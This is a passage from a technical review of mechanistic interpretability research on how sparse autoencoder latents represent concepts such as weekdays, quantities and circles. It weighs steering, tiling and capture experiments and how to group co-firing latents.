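| 512_181 | 26 | Passed | Passed | None |
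| 512_229 | 22 | Passed | Passed | None |
| 512_471 | 10 | Failed | Passed | None |
| 512_504 | 22 | Failed | Passed | None |
| 768_596 | 6 | Passed | Failed | 0.42 |

Most of the clusters that passed are much larger than those for "how" and the apostrophe. Of the four clusters with four to six latents, only 768_596 passed, and only near the corners. In the interior, its coordinates had no predictive value (an R² of −0.003), while the best single latent reached 0.09. So for small clusters, the test found no sign that blends carry extra information on interior tokens, which are the clearest blends. The random clusters have 17, 47 and 51 latents, so they don't help much in judging small clusters either.

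The steering score measures how often pushing the model's activations towards a corner produces text that fits the corner's description. Levinson puts the most weight on 768_596, because it passed the prediction test and has the highest steering score. But the other four clusters that passed have no steering score, because the descriptions of their corners were too unreliable, so no other cluster could have succeeded at both. The score of 0.42 is the best of nine combinations of method and strength, and one of the random clusters reached 0.36 when its score was selected the same way.

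### Several coordinates against one latent

The coordinates have an advantage in the prediction test because three coordinates that sum to one contain two independent numbers, while a single latent provides one. That advantage can be enough to pass the test even if no token is a blend. Suppose each of three latents fires alone on a third of the text, and the average log-probability of some next word is −2, −4 and −6 in the three cases. The coordinates identify all three groups and can account for all of the variance between them. The best single latent separates one group from the other two and accounts for only 75 percent of it.

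Something similar probably happens in cluster 768_596. At each corner, a different latent supplies 97 percent or more of the cluster's activity, so the coordinates near a corner mostly identify which latent is active. It is also uncertain what this cluster represents. Levinson describes the corners as third-person, first-person and second-person language, but the automatic labels for the three latents concern programming, charitable donations and conversational phrases. About 78 percent of the positions near a corner are near the second-person one, and an automatic judge could hardly ever recognise text from that corner using the corner's description.

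In 512_229, one latent supplies nearly all the activity at two of the three corners, so those two corners presumably differ in how strongly that latent fires. At the third corner, the activity is spread over twelve latents, many of them for dates and numbers. A coordinate that adds up twelve related latents could easily predict better than any one of them, even if it doesn't represent a probability. Levinson raises a similar possibility for 512_181, whose 26 latents may capture several distinctions at once.

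Extra coordinates don't guarantee a pass, however. Levinson scored each prediction on text not used to fit it, which penalises coordinates that add only noise. Eight of the 13 clusters failed, as did the random ones. The procedure also gives the single latent one advantage, because it picks the best of up to 26 candidates separately for each of the 50 tokens. I think the clusters that passed contain more information than any one of their latents, but that information isn't necessarily in the latents' relative strengths.

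The reported p-values, some below 10⁻¹⁵, overstate the evidence because the test treats the 50 results as independent, although they all come from the same passages of text. A p-value that small is roughly the minimum possible with 50 comparisons, and it means that the coordinates did better in every one.

A fairer test would compare the coordinates with a prediction from all the cluster's strengths together. If the strengths did just as well, the corners would add nothing. A second test could start from a prediction in which each latent contributes separately, then add the ratios between latents. If the ratios improved the prediction on new text, this would be evidence that the latents need to be interpreted together.

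Levinson regards the findings as preliminary and thinks confirming them would take texts whose correct position in the triangle is known. The "how" cluster could provide something close to this, because the next few words usually reveal which use of "how" it was. One could rescale the strengths to sum to one and collect tokens that are, say, 70 percent degree and 30 percent manner. If the strengths are probabilities, about 70 percent of these tokens should turn out to express degree.

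Detectors that respond to informative cues could pass that test too, so a stricter test would measure how the blend changes. New evidence multiplies the odds between two readings. If "just" before "how" makes degree nine times as likely relative to manner, it should turn a blend of 50 to 50 into 90 to 10, and a blend of 10 to 90 into 50 to 50. A detector that adds a fixed amount of strength for each cue would not produce both changes.

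## Whether the weekday subspace is indivisible and continuous

The span of a cluster is a useful unit only if it doesn't divide into smaller units that can each be understood alone. If the latents' relative strengths carry meaning, the points between their directions should also represent something the language model can use. Researchers have tested both conditions most thoroughly on the days of the week, which several models represent as a circle.

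### When a feature can be split

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* treats a feature as a cloud of points, one for each token on which the feature is active. To see whether it splits, one may rotate the axes and shift the origin in any way, and then divide the coordinates into two parts, a and b. The feature is reducible if some choice makes either of these conditions true:

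- The parts are statistically independent, so p(a, b) = p(a) × p(b). The feature is then called separable.
- The tokens fall into two groups that don't overlap, and b is zero throughout one of them. The feature is then called a mixture.

The latitude and longitude of a place name are separable, because both are always present and neither gives much information about the other. If each dog breed has its own axis, the breeds form a mixture, because only one axis is in use at a time.

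Real data rarely meet these conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how close a feature comes. The separability index is

S = minimum of I(a; b) over all rotations

where I is the mutual information, the number of bits that one part reveals about the other. A feature with S near zero is separable. The mixture index is

M = maximum over v and c of P(|v·f + c| < ε√E[(v·f + c)²])

where f is a token's point, v is a direction and c is a shift. In a plane, v and c define a line, and M is the largest share of tokens that lie in a narrow band around any such line. The width of the band is a small fraction, ε, of the tokens' typical distance from the line. Engels and colleagues set ε to 0.1. An indivisible feature should have a high S and a low M.

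Three invented clusters, each with two latents, show how the measures behave. In each cluster, the decoder directions are perpendicular, so the latents' activation strengths are coordinates in the plane. All the listed points are equally common.

| Arrangement | Strengths of the two latents | S | M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent attributes | 1, 2 or 3 for each, in all nine combinations | 0 bits | 33% |
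| Alternatives | (2, 0), (4, 0), (0, 2), (0, 4) | 1 bit | 50% |
| Sliding scale | (6, 0), (4, 2), (2, 4), (0, 6) | 0 bits | 25% |

All three are reducible. The attributes are independent, and the alternatives never occur together. The points on the sliding scale lie on a straight line, so after a rotation one coordinate varies and the other is constant. The constant coordinate carries no information about the varying one, so S is zero.

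The sliding scale resembles the cluster for "some of" and "all of". If one latent weakens by exactly as much as the other strengthens, the feature varies only along the difference between their decoder directions, so it has one dimension. Describing it with the dictionary would still take both latents, and neither latent's label would fit a token in the middle of the scale. So a pair of latents may need to be read together even if its span is not an irreducible feature.

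The result also depends on overall intensity. If the same four points occurred equally often at their original strength and at double strength, S would rise from 0 to 1 bit, because the possible differences between the strengths would depend on their total. The cluster would then look more two-dimensional, even though it would express the same quantity.

Under a strict reading of the definition, any finite set of points is a mixture. With seven points, for example, a line through two of them separates those two from the other five. Engels and colleagues say they want a multi-dimensional feature to be spread throughout its space, but their mixture index, M, hardly distinguishes a full circle from a few points on it. M is 29 percent for seven equally spaced points and about 22 percent for an evenly filled circle. We therefore need a separate test to tell whether anything lies between the weekdays.

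### Circles among the latents

Engels and colleagues used these measures to rank their 1,000 clusters of GPT-2 latents. They averaged each measure over several planes of principal components, then multiplied S by 1 − M. The circles for weekdays, months and years all ranked in the top 28. Combining the measures by rank instead dropped the months to 105th but barely changed the positions of the weekdays and years. The support for indivisibility is therefore less stable for months than for weekdays.

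The researchers don't know why they found so few other clear cases. They may have failed to recognise some, or most multi-dimensional features may have more than two dimensions, which their plots and tests would handle poorly. The grouping method may be too weak. Few such features may exist, in which case weekdays would be a poor guide to what other clusters contain.

In Mistral 7B's weekday and month circles, tokens for "weekend" lay between Saturday and Sunday, and tokens for "winter" lay between December and January. This could be evidence that the space between named values has a meaning, but the words may land there just because they often occur with both neighbouring values. Prieto and colleagues saw something similar in their network trained only to compress lists of words, where "Christmas" and "summer" lined up with the months they often appear beside.

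### Changing the day in date arithmetic

To test whether models use the circle, Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B got 31 of the 49 weekday questions and 125 of the 144 month questions right. Llama 3 8B got 29 and 143 right. GPT-2 got only 8 and 10 right, about what guessing would achieve, so a model can have the circle and still be unable to do the arithmetic. Of Mistral's 18 wrong answers about weekdays, 13 named the day just before the correct one.

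The main experiment replaced the day in the model's activations. The team took the activation on the day's token, reduced it to its top five principal components, and fitted a linear map from these to positions on a circle. They then moved the activation to another day's position and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over all the prompts. If the model uses the circle, moving Monday to Thursday's position should make it answer "Two days from Monday" with Saturday.

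In early layers, this worked almost as well as replacing the entire activation with one from a prompt about the other day. It usually worked better than replacing all five components. The effect disappeared around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the day to the last token of the prompt.

Another version used the plane that came from Mistral's weekday latents, so it bears more directly on whether a cluster's span is a useful unit. The score was the model's logit (the raw score it turns into a probability) for the original answer minus its logit for the new one, averaged across prompts. A negative score means that the new answer now has the higher logit on average. At layer 8, where both planes were fitted, the plane from the latents scored −2.01 and a plane fitted directly to the activations scored −2.58. At layer 6, they scored −2.32 and 0.03. The plane from the latents was therefore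 slightly worse at layer 8 but much better at layer 6, which is good evidence that these latents together span something the model uses.

The experiment didn't change the weekday latents one at a time, so its success with the plane isn't evidence that the span works better than the individual latents. That success also doesn't show that the model treats the plane as indivisible, because later layers could read the horizontal and vertical positions separately and combine them only when computing the answer.

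Engels and colleagues also moved Mistral's activation to points across the plane, from the centre of the circle to twice its radius. The model's answer depended on the angle. They tested angles between the days but recorded only the highest-scoring answer at each point. Every possible answer is a day, so the resulting map would divide into regions for whole days whether or not the points between days have meanings of their own.

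### The case for a continuous ring

Prieto and colleagues distinguish presence-coding features, which indicate that a discrete property is present, such as that the word is "cat", from value-coding features, which give a number that a linear map can read off, such as a coordinate. They trained a small network to judge the relative positions of American cities, which requires values. Linear probes fitted on some of the cities placed the others on the map with an R² of 0.98. A point between two cities on that map is also a place, but if weekdays are presence-coded, a point between Monday and Tuesday needn't mean anything, even when the seven days form a perfect circle.

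Engels and colleagues tested for intermediate values with phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". At layer 30 of Mistral, the early version shifted Monday towards Sunday and the late version shifted it towards Tuesday. "Morning" and "evening" had similar effects. One would expect these shifts if the angle represented time passing continuously through the week. But the evidence is two plots, without a comparison to phrases unrelated to time.

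In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) used steering, which means changing an activation and observing the model's output. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is two days after Monday?" and took activations from the last token at layer 28 of 32. They averaged the activations for each weekday that was a correct answer, then drew a closed cubic spline, a smooth curve made of cubic polynomials joined end to end, through the seven averages.

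They built a second curve from the model's outputs. Each output is a list of eight probabilities, one for each day and one for everything else. They measured the distance between two lists p and q as

d(p, q) = (1/√2) ‖√p − √q‖

which is 0 for identical lists and 1 for lists that share no possible outcome. The averaged outputs also formed a ring, because the model gave most of the probability to one day and most of the rest to its neighbours. Distances along the two curves had a correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.89 when the researchers measured straight lines through activation space instead.

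Wurgaft and colleagues then moved the activation along the curve in 50 steps, and the probability passed smoothly through the days in order. Along a straight line, it often jumped between days that aren't neighbours. The straight line's outputs also strayed further from ordinary outputs, with an average total score of 0.93 compared with 0.34 for the curve.

They also searched for activations that would produce outputs along the second curve. The paths they found followed the activation curve better than straight lines did (an R² of 0.77 compared with 0.42). So the activation curve wasn't just one of many equally good ways to get smooth outputs.

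The steering comparison is somewhat uneven. Steering along the curve changed 64 components of the activation and left the rest alone, while steering along a straight line replaced the whole activation. Part of the difference in results may come from the straight-line method losing information about the prompt. Also, a model that represents only the seven days, with nothing in between, could produce the same smooth shift in probability from Monday to Tuesday by giving both days some weight.

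### Steps instead of a smooth change

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, Not a Ring*, tested what they call the continuous manifold assumption, that every point on such a curve corresponds to a meaningful value of the concept. They argue that showing continuity requires evidence that activations between the days occur naturally and that these activations affect the model's behaviour as intermediate values would.

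They built the curve in the same way as Wurgaft and colleagues but steered Llama 3.1 8B at layer 2, near the start of the network. In ordinary sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train," they changed the activation on the day's token and measured the effect at the end of the sentence. Equal movements around the curve had very unequal effects. The output hardly changed near each day but changed rapidly between days, so moving steadily around the curve changed the output in steps. This contrast grew stronger through layers 3 to 31.

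They also measured how sensitive the model is at each point. The Jacobian gives the change in every number at layer 28 that results from a very small change at layer 2, and its overall size measures sensitivity to changes in all directions. Across a disc covering the ring and its surroundings, there were seven stable regions where sensitivity was low, each centred on a day and extending outwards like a spoke. The gaps between these regions were more sensitive.

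| Model | Sensitivity between days compared with at the days, all directions | Along the ring only |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.12 times | 3.71 times |
| Mistral 7B | 1.30 times | 6.68 times |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.01 times | 1.34 times |

In Llama and Mistral, the contrast is large for movement along the ring but small for movement in all directions. In GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2, the contrast is weak and appears only along the ring.

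These results favour seven states over a continuous scale if stable regions mark the activations that a model normally encounters. Earlier studies support this link, but Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows what causes stable regions or how reliably they mark normal activations. The researchers also constructed the spline between two days themselves, so high sensitivity along it might mean only that it misses where intermediate activations would lie.

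The names of the days could also produce the pattern, since a model has seven such words to choose from. The team checked this by removing all weekday words from the output before computing probabilities. The pattern weakened but didn't disappear. It also appeared in the logits for random words, and the words that followed it most closely were no more similar to weekday words than random words were. The output vocabulary therefore explains only part of the effect.

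The steps may still depend on the input words. At layer 2, the activation on "Monday" probably still mostly represents the word itself, and no text contains a word halfway between "Monday" and "Tuesday". It would make sense for a model that learned to recognise seven words to treat a slightly altered "Monday" as "Monday".

### Why late steering looks smoother

Gupta and colleagues think Wurgaft and colleagues got smooth results because they steered close to the output. After a change at layer 28, few layers remain to amplify or suppress it. A change at layer 2 passes through many more layers, which can move the activation towards one day or another.

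For example, suppose Tuesday and Monday are the only possible answers, and steering moves the difference between their logits evenly from −3 to 3. The probability of Tuesday is then 27 percent at a difference of −1, 50 percent at 0 and 73 percent at 1. If the intervening layers first multiply the difference by four, the probabilities at the same three points on the path are 2, 50 and 98 percent. Almost all of the change now happens in the middle third of the path, although the steering is as gradual as before.

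To compare the two directly, Gupta and colleagues repeated their measurements on the arithmetic questions. Steering the day's token at layer 2 again produced steps, while steering the answer position at layer 28 produced a smooth change. The difference therefore isn't due to the prompts.

However, the comparison changes the token as well as the layer. The activation at layer 2 represents the day in the question, and the one at layer 28 represents the answer. No single token can be used to compare layers across the whole network. Steering the day's token produced the correct answer about 70 percent of the time up to layer 14, but by layer 22 it never did, because the information had moved to other tokens. Steering the answer position had no effect until layer 18. The fact that the steps grow from one layer to the next is therefore better evidence for the explanation than the contrast between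 layers 2 and 28.

### Clock time, doubt and ordinary text

Even if steering produces steps, some inputs might naturally place activations between the days. Gupta and colleagues looked for such inputs in Llama 3.1 8B, starting with prompts of the form "It was {time} on {day}." and reading the activation on the day's token. Early hours shifted it towards the previous day and late hours towards the next, as Engels and colleagues had found. But the shift was at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were about 44 to 60 degrees apart. If the angle represented time evenly, midnight would be halfway to the next day, about 26 degrees from noon. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", produced shifts of similar size.

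The model represents clock time mostly outside the weekday plane. The main direction for time was at 88 degrees to the plane, and 99.8 percent of the variation between hours lay outside it. A further test used prompts that call for an hour, such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the activation up to halfway to the next or previous day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. A change of the same size along the direction from early to late, with its component along the ring removed, moved the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. This is strong evidence that the model doesn't use the angle to determine the time.

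The points between days might instead represent uncertainty about which day is meant. To test this, Gupta and colleagues wrote 6,720 prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." The prompts covered every pair of days in both orders and five levels of preference, from always one day to always the other. They read the activation on the full stop at layer 28.

The activations clustered near the directions of the two named days, with few in between. When the prompt favoured neither day, they moved towards the centre. For days two apart, their average radius fell from 0.56 to 0.43 of the ring's radius, and across all separations it was 21 to 27 percent smaller than for prompts that clearly favoured one day. The angle from the nearest day's direction stayed at about a fifth of the angle between neighbouring days. As the prompt came to favour the other day, 76 to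 95 percent of the activations lined up with that day's direction and moved outwards again.

This pattern is also evidence against the model representing probabilities in the way Shai and colleagues found in small transformers. In those transformers, an even split between two states lies at the midpoint of the straight line between them. For days three apart, that midpoint is 0.22 of the radius from the centre of the circle, in the direction halfway between the two days. The activations moved inwards but did not turn to that direction. Their average would still lie between the two days, because it would combine two separate groups.

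Five other sets of prompts, with wording such as "perhaps" or explicit percentages, gave similar results. But the two groups were too close to separate clearly for neighbouring days, where a continuous ring is most plausible. "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday" doesn't necessarily make the model uncertain, because it also describes a timetable, and the model may be certain that flights leave on both days. In ordinary text, the team found that the ring shrinks to about a tenth of its size on tokens after the weekday, so the full stop may be a poor place to look for a detailed representation of the day.

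For the test on ordinary text, the team collected 49,678 web page excerpts, each 16 tokens long and ending in a weekday. They used about a third to find the weekday plane and analysed the remaining 32,799. The gaps between days at first seemed well filled, because activations for the same day had a typical spread of 0.65 times the ring's radius and neighbouring days were only 0.90 times the radius apart.

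Most of this spread came from the preceding text. For each excerpt, the researchers replaced the last word with each of the other six days, averaged the seven activations and subtracted the average. This removes any shift the text applies equally to all seven days, but would preserve a rotation towards the next or previous day. The spread fell to 0.23, and seven separate groups appeared, so the text before a weekday mostly shifts the whole ring without rotating it. Context could also shift points in a plot of any other co-firing cluster, making a token seem to lie between two meanings.

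Every excerpt in the sample ended in the name of a day, so the sample excluded words like "weekend" and "midweek" that might lie between days. Engels and colleagues did find "weekend" there. The results show that "Monday" doesn't shift towards Tuesday in ordinary text, but they don't establish that the space between the days is empty.

### From weekdays to quantities

The evidence suggests that Llama represents the names of the days as seven states arranged in a circle, but doesn't use the angles between them to represent time. A dictionary could describe such states well with one latent for each day, and the relative strengths of two day latents would then encode little. This agrees with the weekday cluster in GPT-2 Small, where each spoke fires on its own day and the hub marks a missing space. The plane would still be useful because it shows how the days are arranged and lets a researcher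 change one day into another.

But Gupta and colleagues studied activations directly, without a sparse autoencoder, so their results don't show how a dictionary would divide the space. They also point out that weekdays are especially likely to look discrete, because the concept has only seven values. By contrast, a model has a reason to represent the range between "some of" and "all of", because ordinary phrases such as "a third of", "half of" and "most of" have meanings within it.

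A network can represent intermediate values when its task requires them. Wurgaft and colleagues trained a small network to predict the next frame of a simple video of a car in a valley, where the car's position can take any value. When they moved the activation along a fitted curve, the predicted car moved smoothly up the hill, while a straight path through activation space produced blurred or ambiguous cars. These images are more convincing than the 0.99 correlation between distances along the activation and output curves, which is weak evidence because the researchers calculated the output probabilities from the activations themselves.

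The ages in their language-model tests are closer to quantities, since a person can be any number of years old. Steering from one age to another in Llama 3.1 8B passed through the ages in order. But the steering was again at layer 28, so the model might still represent each age as a separate state in its early layers.

Gupta and colleagues' methods would work well on the "of" cluster. One could put "some of", "a third of", "half of", "most of" and "all of" into the same sentence, subtract their average activation, and see whether the phrases lie in order or form separate groups. One could then steer from "some of" to "all of" in an early layer, where any steps would be easier to see. If the model represents a continuous quantity, "half of" should have its effect roughly where its own activation lies. If the model's predictions change in steps, with a stable region around each phrase, the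 relative strengths probably identify a phrase instead of measuring an amount.

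## When a few latents span a concept and when they divide it up

A dictionary can represent a range of quantities with a few latents that all fire on every phrase in the range, with only their proportions changing. It can also divide the range so that each latent covers its own part, much as each weekday latent fires on its own day. In April 2026, Bhalla and colleagues precisely defined these possibilities and tested which occur in trained dictionaries.

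### Capture, shattering and dilution

In this model, an activation vector is the sum of one point from each concept that is present. A concept's points form a smooth shape, or manifold, such as a line, a ring or a curved surface. The number that matters here is k, the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the shape. Specifying a position on a ring takes only one number, the angle, but the ring spans a plane, so its k is 2. A position on a helix also takes one number, but a helix has a k of 3.

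A dictionary captures a concept if one fixed set S of at most k latents reconstructs every point x of the concept to within a small error ε:

‖x − Σ fᵢdᵢ‖ ≤ ε, summed over the latents i in S

The set stays the same across the whole concept and only the strengths change, so the strengths serve as coordinates.

A dictionary may also have more than k latents for a concept and use different ones in different regions. Bhalla and colleagues call this tiling and distinguish two forms. In shattering, the sets of latents active in different regions hardly overlap. In dilution, the sets overlap a lot, but no group of k latents accounts for the whole concept.

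| | Active at one point | What changes along the concept | Latents in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | The whole group | Only the strengths | At most k |
| Shattering | One or very few | Which latent is active | Many more than k |
| Dilution | Several, partly redundant | Both | Many more than k |

Relative strengths matter most under capture, because the same latents are active everywhere. Under shattering, knowing which latent is active is almost enough. The "of" cluster in Gemma resembles dilution in that its hub fires on every phrase while its spokes fire on only some, but it has only four latents, so it doesn't fit any of the three cases neatly.

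### When capture follows

Bhalla and colleagues prove that capture follows from three conditions. First, the dictionary must contain k latents whose directions span exactly the space that holds the concept. Second, no two directions in the dictionary may be too similar. If μ is the largest cosine similarity between any two of them, ignoring its sign, then

μ < 1 / (2k − 1)

Third, the dictionary must reconstruct the concept with small error. The k latents alone can then reconstruct every point with an error of the same order.

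For a concept in a plane, μ must be below 1/3, so every two directions must be at least 71 degrees apart. But among any three lines through a point in a plane, two always meet at 60 degrees or less. The condition therefore excludes a third latent in the plane, which rules out tiling from the start. Real dictionaries can easily fail to meet it. For example, Engels and colleagues linked the latents in Mistral's weekday cluster because their cosine similarities were at least 0.5.

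The theorem also concerns an idealised decoder rather than the trained encoder. Bhalla and colleagues keep the dictionary's directions but calculate the strengths by orthogonal matching pursuit. This procedure picks the direction that best fits the vector, subtracts its contribution and repeats the search on the remainder. A trained encoder instead calculates all the strengths in one step, and it can't produce negative strengths as matching pursuit can.

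### Three latents for one circle

Covering a circle centred on the origin takes at least three latents, even though two directions span its plane, because activation strengths can't be negative. At best, two latents account for just under 75 percent of the variance of points spread evenly around the circle.

Suppose three latents point at 0, 120 and 240 degrees on a circle of radius one. Each point on the circle between two of these directions is a weighted sum of those two latents.

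| Position on the circle | Latent at 0° | Latent at 120° | Latent at 240° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 30° | 1.15 | 0.58 | 0 |
| 60° | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 90° | 0.58 | 1.15 | 0 |
| 120° | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 180° | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Each latent fires on two thirds of the circle, and each pair fires together on one third. If the latents fired independently within the circle, each pair would fire together on four ninths of it (2/3 × 2/3). The pairs therefore co-fire less often than they would by chance, even though the three latents together reconstruct one plane. The three never all fire at once, so latents can span a plane without the same set firing at every point on it.

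The comparison with chance reverses in ordinary text, where most tokens don't involve the concept. If the circle is present on 1 percent of tokens, each latent fires on 0.67 percent of all tokens and each pair fires together on 0.33 percent. If the latents were independent, each pair would fire together on only 0.0044 percent, so the actual rate is 75 times the chance rate. Their Jaccard similarity is 1/3 in both cases.

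A circle that isn't centred on the origin is easier to capture. If a circle has radius 1 and its centre lies 1.41 from the origin, at right angles to its plane, three perpendicular latents spaced evenly around the line from the origin through the centre can reconstruct every point. Each latent is active at all but one point on the circle. The weekday rings may resemble this case, since the first principal component of the decoded weekday clusters mostly reflected overall intensity. But the sparsity penalty still favours tiling, because the three latents' activations total 2.45 at every point, while a single latent pointing directly at a point can reconstruct it with an activation of 1.73.

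### What small autoencoders do with a circle

A trained encoder can't produce the strengths in the table exactly. With ReLU, it applies one linear formula wherever a latent is active, but the latent at 0 degrees needs a different formula on each side of its own direction. If a single formula gives the right strength at 0 degrees and at both ends of the latent's range, it gives 0.67 instead of 1 at 60 degrees. Four latents avoid this problem if they point both ways along two perpendicular axes. Each strength is then the coordinate along that latent's direction, with negative values replaced by zero.

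This may help explain a result from Michaud, Gorton and McGrath's *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025). They trained small autoencoders with ReLU and an L1 penalty on artificial shapes. When all the points of a circle were at the same distance from the centre, autoencoders with 4, 8 and 24 latents divided it into shorter and shorter arcs, and the loss kept falling slightly. When the distance varied between 0.5 and 2, the loss stopped improving beyond about two latents per dimension. Michaud and colleagues think these latents probably point in opposite directions along each axis. JumpReLU gave similar results.

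Tiling is harder when points vary in their distance from the origin, because a latent with a fixed threshold covers a wider arc for points farther out. For example, a latent that fires when the coordinate along its direction exceeds 0.45 covers 26 degrees on either side at a distance of 0.5, but 77 degrees at a distance of 2. Arcs that fit together at one distance therefore overlap at another. In the four-latent arrangement, each latent fires on half the circle, and opposite latents never fire together. Perpendicular latents fire together on a quarter of the circle, exactly as often as they would if they fired independently there.

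Michaud and colleagues consider varying distances more realistic, because a feature's intensity usually varies. If they are right, large dictionaries may not waste many latents on tiling. Otherwise, the waste could be large. In one of their simulations, a dictionary with 100 million latents found only 3 million features, because dividing a single common concept more finely kept lowering the loss.

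They also looked for signs of fine tiling in Gemma Scope. If 24 evenly spaced latents tile a circle, neighbouring directions have a cosine similarity of 0.97. Few latents at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B had such a close neighbour, and in the one dictionary where they examined these latents, the neighbours never fired in over 250 million tokens. Very fine tiling therefore seems rare in these dictionaries. Coarser tiling would be harder to notice, since with twelve latents the similarity between neighbours is only 0.87.

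### Known shapes in artificial data

Bhalla and colleagues first used data with a known structure to see which regime a trained dictionary ends up in. They created 48 shapes, six each of circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat disks and line segments, and placed each in a random subspace of a 128-dimensional space. Every data point was the sum of points from four of the shapes, plus a little noise. They trained autoencoders with 512 latents on two million such points, fixing the number of active latents at values from 3 to 25.

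For each shape, the researchers picked the few latents whose decoder directions best accounted for its variation and measured how well the activations of those latents alone reconstructed the shape. Reconstruction was best when about four latents were active and got worse with fewer or more. Unrelated shapes shared latents when very few were active. When many were active, redundant latents fired for each point and responded less specifically.

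However, four active latents are only one for each of the four shapes present, and every type of shape except the line segment needs at least two dimensions. So even at the best setting, most shapes can't have had a full group of k latents active on every point. The scoring is also strict because the researchers centred all the shapes on the origin, and, as with the circle, k non-negative latents can't cover a shape that surrounds the origin. The experiment is better evidence that the number of active latents affects how a dictionary divides concepts than that capture occurs at the best setting.

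### Dictionaries for Llama

The team trained dictionaries on a real language model, using layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and 500 million tokens of text. Each dictionary had about 33,000 or 66,000 latents and one of five designs. One design used an L1 penalty, and another used JumpReLU. TopK fixed the number of active latents per token, while BatchTopK fixed the average number per token over a batch. Matryoshka nested smaller dictionaries inside larger ones. The main analysis covered only dictionaries that explained more than 85 percent of the variance in the activations.

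Bhalla and colleagues varied one concept at a time in sentences such as "They are 40 years old", and collected the activation at the last token. Besides age, the concepts included temperature, colour, years, days of the week, places and political bias. They counted how many latents were needed to reconstruct the variation in each concept. Averaged over concepts and designs, the explained variance kept rising well beyond k latents before levelling off. They conclude that these dictionaries dilute concepts.

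The finding probably holds in general, but the published curve is an average, so some concepts may still be captured. The true k of a concept in a real model is also hard to know. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) studied how an image-recognition network represents the orientation of curves, which is a single angle. One plane held only 59 percent of the variation recovered, and two more planes held another 18 and 12 percent. If Llama's concepts also extend into extra dimensions, a dictionary would need more latents than a simple line or ring would suggest, without any of them being redundant.

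The number of active latents may matter too. For most of the Llama dictionaries, L0 was 64, 128 or 256, and nobody knows how many concepts are present on a typical token. The "of" cluster was sharper in a sparser Gemma dictionary, which suggests that a sparser dictionary might capture more of these concepts.

Many latents also share the concept of months in Mistral 7B. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* found 77 latents that respond to the names of months. The 12 that contributed most supplied 28 percent of the total activity of all 77 on those names. The same paper introduces an autoencoder whose units are small subspaces, and two of the eight subspaces selected for months supplied 67 percent of the activity. The two percentages aren't fully comparable, since a subspace has several directions and a latent has one, but the activity is clearly spread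 across many latents.

### Tuning curves for years

Bhalla and colleagues also plotted how strongly individual latents fire as a concept's value changes. They compare these plots to the tuning curves of neurons, such as cells in the visual cortex that respond most to edges at a particular angle. Most latents fired over a limited range of values, rising and falling smoothly, and their ranges overlapped. Goodfire's summary of its research, *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, gives temperature as an example. A latent labelled "Cold weather and its effects" fires at one end of the scale, and one for extreme heat fires at the other.

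Most dictionaries represented years with some latents that fired on a particular last digit and others that fired on a particular decade. This is closer to a compositional code than to tiling. Ten latents for the digits and twenty for the decades could identify 200 years, and a person could label each latent separately and combine the labels. The pattern may be partly due to Llama's tokenizer, which splits numbers into groups of up to three digits, so "1987" becomes "198" and "7". The activations came from the last token, so a latent that fires on years ending in 7 may simply respond to the token "7".

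For the days of the week, the team took points from the space around the ring and coloured each by its most active latent. The days fell into separate regions, whose boundaries depended on the autoencoder's design. But colouring by the strongest latent always divides a plot into regions, even where several latents are almost equally strong. The tuning curves are better evidence about blends because they show how strongly several latents fire at the same value.

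### A model of which latents fire together

If a dictionary spreads a concept over many latents, someone has to work out which ones belong together. Counting shared tokens, as Clarke and colleagues did, misses latents that never fire together and can link two that merely both fire with a third. Bhalla and colleagues address both problems with the Ising model, which physicists first used to study magnets. Each latent has a state s, which is +1 if it is active and −1 if it isn't, and the probability of a whole pattern of states is

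p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

where the first sum runs over all pairs of latents. The value hᵢ accounts for how often latent i fires overall. The coupling Jᵢⱼ measures the direct link between latents i and j when the states of all the others are fixed. Turning latent j on multiplies the odds that latent i is active by e^(4J). A coupling of 0.5 therefore makes the odds about 7.4 times as high, and a coupling of −0.5 lowers them by the same factor. A coupling of zero means that neither latent carries any information about the other once the rest are known.

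A positive coupling means that two latents tend to fire together, and a negative one means that they exclude each other. Bhalla and colleagues expect mostly positive couplings under capture, mostly negative ones under shattering and a mixture under dilution. They fit the model to the active latents, then group latents by the size of their couplings, ignoring the sign. Latents that never fire on the same token can therefore end up in one group, so the method might group seven weekday latents without a hub. Finally, they check that a few principal components account for most of a group's activity.

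Detecting that rare latents exclude each other takes a lot of data. If two latents each fire on one token in 10,000 and are independent, they should fire together on only about one in 100 million. Finding no shared tokens in a sample of ten million would therefore be almost no evidence that they exclude each other, unless other latents in the model indicate that the concept is present.

The sign of a coupling also depends on the sample. When the circle from the earlier example is present, nearly every token activates exactly two of its three latents, so if one is on, the other two exclude each other, and the couplings are strongly negative. But if the circle is present on only 1 percent of tokens, and the model includes only these three latents, the best-fitting couplings are about +0.97, because each latent's activity then mainly indicates that the circle is present. Since pairwise couplings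 can't express a rule about three latents at once, the fitted model also predicts that all three fire together on about 0.3 percent of tokens, although they never do. Positive couplings in ordinary text are therefore not enough to establish capture.

### Comparing ways to group latents

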